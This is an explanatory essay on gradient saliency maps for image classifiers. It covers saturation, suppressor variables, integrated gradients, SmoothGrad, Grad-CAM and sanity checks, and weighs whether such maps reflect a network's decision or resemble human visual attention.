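# Gradient saliency maps as a stand-in for selective attention, and how they compare with human visual attention

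## The comparison between gradient maps and human attention

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label such as "dog". A gradient saliency map, or gradient map, shows for each pixel of the photograph how strongly the classifier's score for a label would change if that pixel changed slightly. Brighter pixels in the map mark larger changes. Many researchers describe these bright pixels as the places the classifier "attends to" or "looks at". Some compare gradient maps with records of where people look, to find out whether classifiers and people pick out the same parts of a photograph.

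In a hypothetical example, twenty people each view a photograph for a few seconds while an eye tracker records their gaze. The photograph shows a brown terrier on grass, slightly right of center and facing the camera, with a red ball in the lower left corner. The map of where people looked is bright over the dog's face, dimmer over the ball and almost blank over the grass. The gradient map for "dog" is messier, with bright dots concentrated around the head and along the back, and some scattered across the grass. After slight blurring, the gradient map looks similar to the gaze map, at least around the face.

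The photograph is invented, but its details are typical. In *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019), researchers used 700 photographs that 15 people had viewed. They identified the spots where gaze had clustered and sorted them into 12 categories, including animal heads. Classifiers can depend on heads too. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, describes how Zeiler and Fergus slid a small grey square across a picture of a Pomeranian and found that the score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. The speckle is also typical, as *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes raw gradient maps as visually noisy.

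A match between the two maps might show that the classifier and the twenty people attended to the same thing, but it could have other explanations. The dog stands near the middle of the frame, where photographers tend to put dogs and where people tend to look whatever is there. It also supplies most of the edges in the picture, since the lawn is plain. And a classifier could depend on the dog's face, as people do, without any internal process that deserves to be called attention.

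### From pixels to a score, and from gaze to a map

An image classifier takes a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, and computes a score, or logit, for each class it can recognise. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the scores are 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "ball", softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 87 per cent. If the cat score fell to 1, the probability of "dog" would rise to about 96 per cent, although the dog score had not changed. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred scores to probabilities when they generated pictures typical of a class. They also used the score to compute their gradient maps.

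If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the dog score by 0.002, the slope, or derivative, for that pixel is about 0.2. If brightening another pixel by the same amount lowers the score by 0.002, its slope is about −0.2. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the pixels. A gradient map shows only the size of each slope, so these two pixels would look equally bright in it, even though brightening one raises the score and brightening the other lowers it.

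Research on this subject involves two designs of classifier, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights over the image and records how well each place matches each grid. Later layers repeat the operation on those records, which lets them respond to larger and more complex patterns, and a last step combines the final records into class scores. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, describes each patch by a list of numbers, and at every layer updates each list with a weighted mix of the others. Engineers call this weighting "attention", but it is a step in the model's calculation and is different from a gradient map.

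When people look at a photograph, their eyes jump from spot to spot, resting on each for a fraction of a second. Each rest is called a fixation, and researchers blur fixations to make a map. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) used a blur with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Gaze is one source of what can be called a human selection map, which shows the parts of an image that people look at, click on, or need in order to recognise it.

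The usual way to compare two maps is with a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1 calculated from the two maps' values at every pixel. The coefficient is 1 if the values rise and fall together along a straight line, about 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) combines it with four other measures to compare maps from vision transformers with maps of human fixations. The coefficient doesn't show why two maps are similar, and two maps that both happen to be brighter in the middle will correlate.

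### Two meanings of "saliency"

In vision science, saliency means how much a place in an image stands out from its surroundings. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) gives the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos, and traces the saliency map to *Shifts in selective visual attention* (Koch and Ullman, 1985). Koch and Ullman proposed that the visual system registers elementary features, such as colour, orientation and movement, in parallel maps. A winner-take-all network, in which the strongest signal suppresses the rest, then selects the most conspicuous location, and only that location's properties pass to a central stage. Suppressing the selected location shifts the selection to the next most conspicuous one.

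Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) turned the proposal into a working program in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*. The program compares each place in a photograph with its surroundings in brightness, colour and orientation at several scales, then merges the resulting 42 feature maps into one saliency map. It selects the highest point on that map, suppresses it and moves on. In their example photograph, it first selects an orange telephone box, after 92 milliseconds of simulated time. It selects the box because the colour differs so much from the surroundings, not because it recognises a telephone box.

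Simonyan and his colleagues used gradient maps to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score. They had trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and they reasoned that the pixels with the largest derivatives are those that need to change least to move the score most. They wrote that such pixels could be expected to lie on the object, and they tested this by using the maps to locate objects in a public competition. Even with five guesses allowed, their method misplaced or missed the object in 46.4 per cent of test images. The winning entry had an error of 29.9 per cent, but it had been trained on object locations, while their network had been trained only on labels. The maps therefore carried information about where objects were. Simonyan and his colleagues made no claim about human attention, and none of their paper's thirteen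 references is about it.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) had used a similar idea earlier. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, they explained single decisions by the gradient of the class probability, which they called an "explanation vector". The word "saliency" entered neural network research separately. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) defined an input's saliency as the change in a network's training error when that input is removed. They took the term from work on pruning, where a connection's saliency measures the harm that deleting it would do. Their maps marked the regions of brain scans that were most useful for predicting what the person in the scanner was doing.

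A conspicuity map of the dog photograph may well peak on the ball, a small patch of red on green, and the map does not depend on a classifier or on the question being asked. A gradient map is specific to one classifier and one class, so the map for "ball" can differ from the map for "dog" in the same photograph. The maps also differ in whether the system uses them. The 1998 program uses its saliency map to select the next location, but a classifier computes its scores without the gradient map, which a researcher calculates afterwards.

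"Saliency" can mean either how conspicuous part of an image is or how much it contributes to a network's output, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) cites the 1998 definition of saliency as conspicuity and infers that saliency maps help to find the pixels that contribute most to a network's categorisation. This doesn't follow, because a conspicuous ball need not contribute anything to the score for "dog". *AutoSIGHT* (2025) treats "human saliency" and "model saliency" as two versions of one quantity, and describes methods that train a network to bring the second closer to the first. A third usage adds to the confusion, since "saliency models" are often networks trained to predict human fixations, and their maps show where people are expected to look.

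There is also an argument for treating gradient maps as attention. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, define a network's attention as the gradient with respect to the input. They argue that if small changes at a pixel can have a large effect on the output, "it is logical to assume that the network is 'paying attention'" to that pixel. They wanted a quantity that a small network could learn to copy from a larger one, and the definition can be useful for that purpose whether or not it describes attention in the psychologist's sense. Similar phrasing still appears in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written largely by an AI model, which describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

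### The argument in four premises

To get from two similar maps of a dog to a claim about shared attention takes four premises.

1. A gradient map reflects the network's decision.
2. The pixels with large gradients are those the network used in reaching that decision.
3. Using some parts of an image more than others is selective attention.
4. A human selection map shows what people selected, so overlap between the maps shows shared selection.

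If all four premises hold, the network and the people attended to the same parts of the image wherever their maps agree. Premises 1 to 3 would be enough for a gradient map to stand in for the network's attention. Premise 4 is needed only for the comparison with people.

Premise 1 needs stating because a simple edge filter, which has never learned to recognise anything, will also draw the outline of a dog. A map that reflects a network's decision must change when the computation behind that decision changes. Bau recounts a 2018 experiment in which some gradient-based methods produced nearly the same maps after the experimenters scrambled a network's top-layer weights.

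A map could pass that test and still highlight the wrong pixels, so premise 2 requires more. A map is called faithful if it correctly shows what the output depends on. As a small example of how one might check this, Birchfield pasted a white square into the top left corner of every car image in a training set of cats and cars. The resulting network classified 98 per cent of test images correctly when the square was present and 63 per cent when it was not, so it had clearly learned to use the square. Its gradient map peaked in that corner in 96 per cent of the images with the square and 56 per cent of those without it. One could say that the network used the empty corner too, because the missing square is evidence for "cat", or that it did not, because the gradient reflects what would happen if something were there.

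Experiments on pixels can't settle premise 3 by themselves, because it depends on what selective attention is. The term usually means giving some information priority in processing at the expense of other information. Itti and Koch describe a bottleneck that lets only a small part of what reaches the eye into short-term memory and awareness. A bathroom scale's reading depends on a person's weight and not on the colour of their socks, but few people would say that the scale attends to weight. Anyone who accepts the premise has to say what a classifier has that the scale lacks, or accept a notion of attention broad enough to include the scale.

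Premise 4, which concerns people, can also fail. People can attend to something without moving their eyes to it (covert attention). They also have viewing habits that depend little on what the picture contains. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) reports that four networks trained on records of human attention were driven by distance from the centre of the frame. The paper attributes this to people's habit of attending near the middle of almost any image, which the networks learned.

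Even if gradient maps match human attention well, the argument fails if premise 1 or 2 is false. If a gradient map did little more than trace the edges in a photograph, and people tend to look at places with many edges, the correlation could be high even though both premises were false.

### What depends on the answer

People use maps like these to decide whether to trust a classifier. A map that highlights the dog's face is reassuring, while one that highlights the lawn suggests that the network has learned to associate grass with dogs. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) examines how people judge whether a map captures a given object, and treats that judgement as part of AI-assisted decision-making. But viewers check the map against their own idea of what matters in the picture. If premise 2 fails, a network that relies on the grass can still produce a map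 of the dog, and viewers will trust the network for the wrong reason. In medicine, such a mistake could be serious. *AutoSIGHT* cites a chest X-ray benchmark in which all seven methods tested performed poorly when measured against human experts. One of them was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to make a coarser map.

Many vision scientists have a different aim, which is to learn how far these networks can serve as models of human sight. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) uses Grad-CAM to produce its "attention maps" for the networks. In such studies, human agreement, the measured similarity between a network's map and a human selection map, serves as evidence about whether the network selects as people do. Low agreement is as hard to interpret as high agreement. A network might depend on the dog's face exactly as people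 do and still score badly because its raw gradients are too noisy to line up with a smooth map of fixations.

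## What a gradient map measures

A gradient map comes from approximating a classifier by a much simpler model. The approximation holds only for very small changes to a photograph, so the map may not show the effect of a large change, such as removing a dog from the scene.

### From a class score to a picture

Simonyan and colleagues began with a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If a pixel has a weight of 3, raising its value by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, whatever the other pixels are. The size of each weight therefore shows how much its pixel matters. Statisticians read linear regression coefficients in much the same way, and *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient* (Hechtlinger, 2016) proposes the gradient as the counterpart of those coefficients for more complex models.

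A deep network's score is not a weighted sum of pixels, but a weighted sum can approximate it close to any one photograph. Let x be the photograph, written as a list of n pixel values, S(x) the class score, and h a small change to the photograph. The first-order Taylor approximation is

S(x + h) ≈ S(x) + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where the weights are the gradient: each wᵢ is the slope ∂S/∂xᵢ, measured at x. The approximation gets worse as h grows, because the slopes themselves change from one image to another.

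One could estimate each slope by changing one pixel value slightly and running the network again. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so this would take 150,528 extra runs. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in a single backward pass. The network first processes the photograph as usual and stores its intermediate values. The backward pass then starts from the class score and works towards the pixels, using the chain rule at each layer to combine the slopes it has already found. Many networks contain ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. A tiny change to a negative number doesn't affect a ReLU's output, so the backward signal becomes zero there. The signal passes through unchanged where the number was positive.

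The result is three slopes per pixel, some positive and some negative, and turning them into a picture takes several more steps. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and kept the largest value, so a pixel with slopes of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a brightness of 0.5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, added the three absolute values instead, which would give the same pixel 0.8. Simonyan and colleagues also averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

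*SmoothGrad* gives a reason for dropping the signs: the slopes for "ball" tend to be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, though both images show a ball equally well. The sign is useful for handwritten digits that are always white on black. The same paper notes that a few pixels often have far larger slopes than the rest, which can leave the map almost entirely black unless one caps the values, for instance at the 99th percentile. Dropping the signs, capping the values and blurring the map can all change a map's correlation with human gaze without any change to the network.

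### Four meanings of "important"

People who call a pixel or a feature "important" to a classifier may mean any of four things.

- Local sensitivity is the size of the slope ∂S/∂xᵢ at this particular photograph.
- Contribution relative to a baseline is the share of the difference S(x) − S(x′) that a method credits to the feature, where x′ is a reference image, often a black one.
- A network uses a feature if changing that feature, within the range found in real images, changes the prediction.
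- A feature is informative about the label if knowing its value changes the probabilities of the labels.

How informative a feature is depends on the photographs and their labels, not on any network. If every dog in a collection wears a red collar and no cat does, the collar is informative, even if a classifier trained on the collection relies on snouts and not collars. A pixel's contribution depends on both the network and the chosen baseline. A black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black image, because its value is the same in both, but the gradient at that pixel can still be large.

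A gradient map shows local sensitivity, whereas premise 2 says that the pixels with large gradients are the ones the network used. Sensitivity and use are connected. Hechtlinger points out that an input has no influence on the model if its slope is zero for every possible image. A zero slope at one photograph isn't enough to show that the input has no influence. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one should test what a model relies on by altering the image and measuring the response, and that gradient methods do not measure this causal relation directly.

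### Saturation

Suppose that a toy dog detector has two inputs, x₁ for the evidence of a snout and x₂ for the evidence of ears, each between 0 and 1. It adds them and caps the total at 1:

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small network of this kind. A photograph that clearly shows a snout and ears gives the inputs (1, 1). Their sum is 2, but the score is capped at 1, so a slight change to either input doesn't change the score. This flattening is called saturation. It makes the gradient (0, 0), so a gradient map would be black even though the score depends only on these two inputs.

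Removing either the snout or the ears alone lowers the sum to 1 and leaves the score at 1. Removing both lowers the score to 0. A test that covered one part at a time would therefore miss both parts, just as the gradient does. The snout affects the score only when the ears are hidden, so whether the detector uses it depends on what else is in the picture.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents integrated gradients, a method designed for this problem. The method averages each input's slope over a series of images that runs in a straight line from a baseline to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the total change in the input. With a baseline of (0, 0), the images along the way have inputs (α, α), where α rises from 0 to 1. Until α reaches 0.5, the sum 2α is below the cap and both slopes are 1. After that, both slopes are 0. Each input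 therefore has an average slope of 0.5 and changes by 1, so it gets a contribution of 0.5. The two contributions add up to 1, the difference between the scores at the photograph and the baseline.

Real networks saturate too. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues tested a 22-layer network, trained to recognise 1,000 classes of object, on thirty photographs, each shown at a range of brightness from black to normal. For every photograph, the probability of the top class levelled off before the image reached its normal brightness, and for most at about a fifth of normal. The class scores before softmax flattened as well, so the levelling can't be explained entirely by softmax keeping probabilities from going above 1.

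They also examined a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the network did not need them to recognise the camera. This is a striking case against premise 2, but it is a single photograph. The researchers also took the gradient of the probability, which depends partly on the scores of rival classes, so a map made from the class score might have looked different. They found that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other photographs too.

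Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the slopes for important features are steep early in training and flatten once the network has learned those features well. If they are right, a gradient map may be faintest on the features the network has learned best.

### Suppressor variables

A gradient can also be large for a feature that cannot predict the label on its own. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe a classifier that receives two channels of a brain recording. The first contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the gradient is as large for the second channel as for the first.

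An equivalent problem for images would be to tell pale dogs from dark ones when the lighting varies. Let s be 1 for a pale dog and −1 for a dark dog, with both equally common, and let d be the strength of the light, which has nothing to do with the kind of dog. The brightness of the coat is x₁ = s + d. The brightness of the wall behind the dog is x₂ = d. The classifier computes

f = x₁ − x₂ = s

and is always right. The wall looks the same on average behind pale dogs and dark dogs, so a classifier that saw only the wall could do no better than chance. The gradient is nevertheless (1, −1), and once the signs are gone, the wall is as bright in the map as the coat.

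Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable because it has no statistical association with the label but improves the prediction by cancelling a disturbance in another feature. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target could act as suppressors in images.

The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In another example from the 2013 paper, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second only 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. In a gradient map, the channel without information about the label would be brighter.

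Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out when this happens in a two-feature problem with noise. Whenever the noise in the two features is correlated, the classifier with the fewest possible errors must give some weight to the suppressor. The researchers count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so by their standard the gradient wrongly marks the suppressor as important. One remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how far the two vary together. In the dog example, this gives 1 for the coat and 0 for the wall.

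The gradient may still correctly show what the classifier uses. Suppose a pale dog stands in light of strength 3, so that the coat has a brightness of 4, the wall has a brightness of 3 and the output is 1. Editing the photograph to raise the wall's brightness to 5, while leaving the coat alone, lowers the output to −1, the answer for a dark dog. The edited values are realistic, since a dark dog in light of strength 5 would produce them. The classifier therefore uses the wall in the sense defined above, because changing the wall within the range of real images changes the prediction.

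Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think that such examples cast doubt on the idea of a model "using a feature", because the output is statistically independent of the suppressor. For example, turning up the lamp brightens the wall and the coat together without changing the output. But premise 2 is about the pixels that reach the network, so editing the photograph is a more relevant test of it than changing the lighting. Suppressors are therefore a weaker objection to premise 2 than saturation is, but they are a strong objection to inferring from a bright wall in the map that walls are evidence for pale dogs.

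Suppressor variables also complicate the comparison with people. A person may allow for the lighting without looking at the wall for long. The gaze map would then be dark where the gradient map is bright, but the low correlation between them would not show that the gradient map was unfaithful. It is hard to say how often this happens with ordinary photographs, because the demonstrations use small, constructed problems. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) also tested methods on problems of this kind, and many popular ones did poorly.

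### How other gradient methods change the calculation

Several methods modify the raw gradient to make it less noisy or closer to a measure of contribution. The table shows their results for the two examples, before any signs are dropped. The dog example uses the pale dog in light of strength 3, with a baseline of (0, 0) for methods that need one.

| Method | Change to the calculation | Snout and ears, at (1, 1) | Coat and wall, at (4, 3) | Main cost |
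|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | Vanishes where the score is flat |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each slope by the pixel value | (0, 0) | (4, −3) | Black pixels always get zero |
| Integrated gradients | Averages slopes between a baseline and the photograph | (0.5, 0.5) | (4, −3) | Depends on the baseline |
| SmoothGrad | Averages slopes over noisy copies | Almost (0, 0) | (1, −1) | Describes a blurred version of the score |
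| Guided backpropagation | Discards negative signals at ReLUs | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | Can miss evidence against a class |
| Grad-CAM | Weights late feature maps by their gradients | Needs feature maps | Needs feature maps | Coarse |

Gradient × input is meant to measure how much each pixel contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to that pixel. In a weighted sum, a pixel's weight multiplied by its value is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In a deep network, the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value is only a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the pixel were set to zero, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) explains. The method still fails under saturation, because the product is zero wherever the gradient is zero. The product can also jump when the output barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a ReLU that outputs zero until its input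 passes 10. The method assigns a contribution of 0 to an input of 9.99 and a contribution of 10.01 to an input of 10.01, though the output rises by only 0.01. Multiplying by the photograph can also make its edges show up in the map even if the gradient has none. This matters for any comparison with people, who may look at the same edges.

Integrated gradients solves the saturation problem in the toy detector, and its contributions always add up to the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline. It needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per photograph instead of one. A larger drawback is that someone must choose the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how this choice affects the contributions for the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each input 0.5, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first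 input 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct because each describes the change from its own baseline, and the first input does not change between (1, 0) and (1, 1). With the usual black baseline, the pixels of a black dog get a contribution of zero, however much the network relies on the dog being black. The images between the baseline and the photograph may also be unlike anything in the network's training data.

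SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding different random noise to each of many copies of a photograph, computing the gradient for each copy and averaging the results. The SmoothGrad paper tracked the gradient values for one pixel while changing a photograph by an amount too small to see. The network's label stayed correct, but the gradient values swung sharply. The paper concluded that the gradient at one exact image means less than an average over very similar images. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

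Sarpong and Commey point out that keeping the signs until after averaging gives the exact gradient of a smoothed score, in which each image's score is replaced by the average over its noisy copies. If the signs are dropped first, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed score. Either way, the map no longer describes the network's response to the original photograph alone. Smoothing does little for saturation when the flat region is wide. With 20 per cent noise, only about one in 5,000 noisy copies of the snout-and-ears input would fall below the cap. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), the noise also pushes some pixel values below black or above white, and these impossible values cause part of the speckle that remains. Speckle is not necessarily an error, though. *SmoothGrad* acknowledges that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision.

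Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* to get clearer pictures of the features that networks learn. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at a ReLU if the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the backward signal itself is negative. This favours features that raise the score and removes much of the clutter, but it can hide features that lower the score, and the result is no longer the gradient in the Taylor approximation. *SmoothGrad* found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of the methods it compared, but was prone to fail on photographs with uniform backgrounds and was the weakest at separating two objects in one photograph. Sarpong and Commey add that replacing the network's weights with random numbers leaves the maps looking much the same.

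Grad-CAM works at a late layer of a convolutional network, usually the last convolutional one. The layer holds feature maps, each a grid that records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell and averages the slopes within each feature map to get one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted feature maps, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. *Grad-CAM* (2016) presents the result as a coarse map of the regions that matter for a chosen class. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), researchers prefer the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

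The loss of detail can be large. With a 7 by 7 grid and a 224 by 224 photograph, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and its value can depend on pixels well outside that square. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the map by one from guided backpropagation to recover fine detail, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that the combination inherits the faults of guided backpropagation. Plain Grad-CAM avoids some of the trouble with raw gradients because its backward pass stops at the late layer, so saturation in earlier layers cannot blank out the map. For the same reason, it does not measure how the score responds to individual pixels. A study that compares Grad-CAM maps with human gaze therefore measures something different from a study that uses pixel gradients, and its maps may correlate better with gaze partly because they are already smooth.

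## Whether a gradient map depends on the network's decision

A classifier's decision depends only on the differences between its class scores, but a gradient map usually shows the slope of a single score. One can therefore change a classifier's gradient maps completely without changing the probabilities it gives any photograph. This is a problem for premise 1, the claim that a gradient map reflects the network's decision.

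### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, base this argument on a well-known property of softmax. Take a network with two classes, whose scores for a photograph x are D(x) for "dog" and C(x) for "cat", and add the same function g(x) to both. The probability of "dog" becomes

e^(D + g) / (e^(D + g) + e^(C + g)) = e^D / (e^D + e^C)

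because the factor e^g appears in every term and cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every photograph, whatever g is. The gradient of g does not cancel in the gradient maps, because each score's gradient now has the gradient of g added to it.

In the following example, one pixel lies on the dog's nose and another on the lawn. g is four times the lawn pixel's brightness, which is 0.5, so it adds 2 to both scores.

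| | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Dog score | 3 | 5 |
| Cat score | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of "dog" | 88% | 88% |
| Slopes of the dog score (nose, lawn) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 4) |
| Slopes of the cat score (nose, lawn) | (−0.3, 0) | (−0.3, 4) |
| Slopes of dog score minus cat score | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, 0) |

In the altered network's map for "dog", the lawn pixel is eight times as bright as the nose pixel, yet changing the lawn pixel cannot affect the probability. If g were large enough and its gradient were a picture of a teapot, every map would show a teapot, whatever the class, and the network's accuracy would stay the same.

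The teapot example is artificial, so the argument shows only what is possible. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not penalise a function shared by all the scores. Experiments are needed to measure how large the shared part is in real networks.

### Comparing a class with its rivals

One fix is to differentiate a quantity that the shared function cannot change, such as the difference between two scores, a class's probability, or the loss (minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability). In the example, the slopes of the probability of "dog" are about (0.084, 0) both before and after adding g.

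Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tested this repair on real networks by repeating experiments from a 2022 paper by Wang and Wang. They made tiny changes to photographs in the directions given by different gradients. Following the gradient of a class score raised that score. Following the gradient of the probability, or of the difference between the class's score and its strongest rival's, raised the probability and the network's accuracy.

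The researchers also examined a network trained to recognise 200 species of bird, using photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two most likely species marked much the same areas and differed mostly in intensity. Maps made from the probability were almost opposites of each other. The researchers then blurred each photograph except for the areas that a map marked as evidence for the second species. Before blurring, that species had an average of 0.288 of the two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 0.461 with the ordinary maps and to 0.759 with the probability maps.

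Maps from ordinary class scores can therefore be very similar for different classes, at least when the classes are as alike as two species of bird. If such a map is bright over the beak, the beak may be evidence for this species in particular or for birds in general.

The repair does not always produce better maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) mentions in a footnote that gradients taken after softmax looked promising at first but did not lead to good methods. It combines the gradients of all the class scores instead. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that when a network is very confident, the loss and its gradients are both close to zero, so slight noise left over from training can dominate the map.

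They also show that two networks can have almost the same loss everywhere but very different loss gradients. Adding a small ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss, where x is one pixel's value on a scale from 0 to 1, changes the loss by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as m × ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope can change by up to 10. An ordinary image file has 256 levels of brightness, and this ripple would pass through about six full waves between one level and the next. The slope would be useless for predicting the effect of even the smallest change the file can record.

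The ripple is a less serious objection to premise 1 than the shared function, because it does change the output slightly and the gradient correctly measures its slope. SmoothGrad would also remove most of the ripple from the map, since the added noise spans many waves and their slopes average out, but it would leave the teapot, whose slopes are the same in every noisy copy.

### Class scores as descriptions of images

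If the gradient of a class score could look like anything, it is puzzling that real maps so often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the scores contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. Suppose a model gives each pair of a photograph and a label a probability proportional to e raised to the class score. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "dog" given the photograph is then the dog term divided by the sum of the terms for all classes, which is exactly the softmax formula. If all classes are equally common, it follows that

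log p(x | dog) = D(x) − constant

where p(x | dog) is the probability density of the photograph x among pictures of dogs. The constant depends on a total over all possible images, which nobody can compute, but it disappears from the gradient because it does not depend on x.

On this reading, the gradient map for "dog" shows where changing pixels would make the photograph more or less typical of dog pictures, which is different from showing what separates dogs from cats. Fur is typical of both, so the map could be bright over the fur even if fur didn't help the network choose between the two labels. The teapot also fits this account, because adding g changes which images are likely under the implicit model but leaves the ratio between the dog and cat densities unchanged.

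Srinivas and Fleuret tested whether gradient maps improve when the implicit model is closer to real images. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. For one version they added score matching, a training term that brings the gradients of the class scores closer to the gradients of the real images' log density. For another they added a term with the opposite effect, and for a third they penalised large gradients. To check the implicit models, they altered random images step by step to raise a class score, then tested whether a separately trained classifier could recognise the results.

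| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images that the other classifier recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| With the opposite term | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the average value of the image. If those pixels are unimportant, accuracy should stay high. Accuracy held up best for the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty, and worst for the network trained with the opposite term. The first two networks might simply tolerate altered images better, so the researchers also tested the ordinary network alone, using the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to replace. The maps from the score-matched and penalised networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its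 own map did. This is easier to explain if a gradient map describes images of the class, which are the same for every network, than if it mainly describes one network's decision.

The results do not show whether the implicit model is the cause. The penalty on large gradients, which was not designed to match any density, gave more recognisable images than score matching did, so smoother gradients might explain the improvement. Srinivas and Fleuret also tried 20 settings of the score-matching term, and seven of them produced less recognisable images than ordinary training did. The best setting reached 85.64 per cent for recognisability, with an accuracy of 75.37 per cent on test photographs. They do not explain why ordinary training should bring the implicit model close to real images, but they still advise against using class-score gradients to interpret a classifier.

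Srinivas and Fleuret's account also changes how to interpret experiments that delete pixels and measure the fall in the class score. Under the implicit model, a lower score means the image has become less typical of the class, but the network may be no less likely to choose that class. They therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

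Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the experiment with scrambled weights that Bau recounts. They replaced the weights of a large convolutional network trained on photographs with random numbers, beginning with the layer nearest the class scores and working down in 17 steps until all the weights were random. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others alone, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

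In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network can do no better than chance on new images, because the labels have nothing to do with what the images show. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, those maps cannot explain how the images relate to their labels.

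The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. The guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. When the labels were random, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of each digit as evidence.

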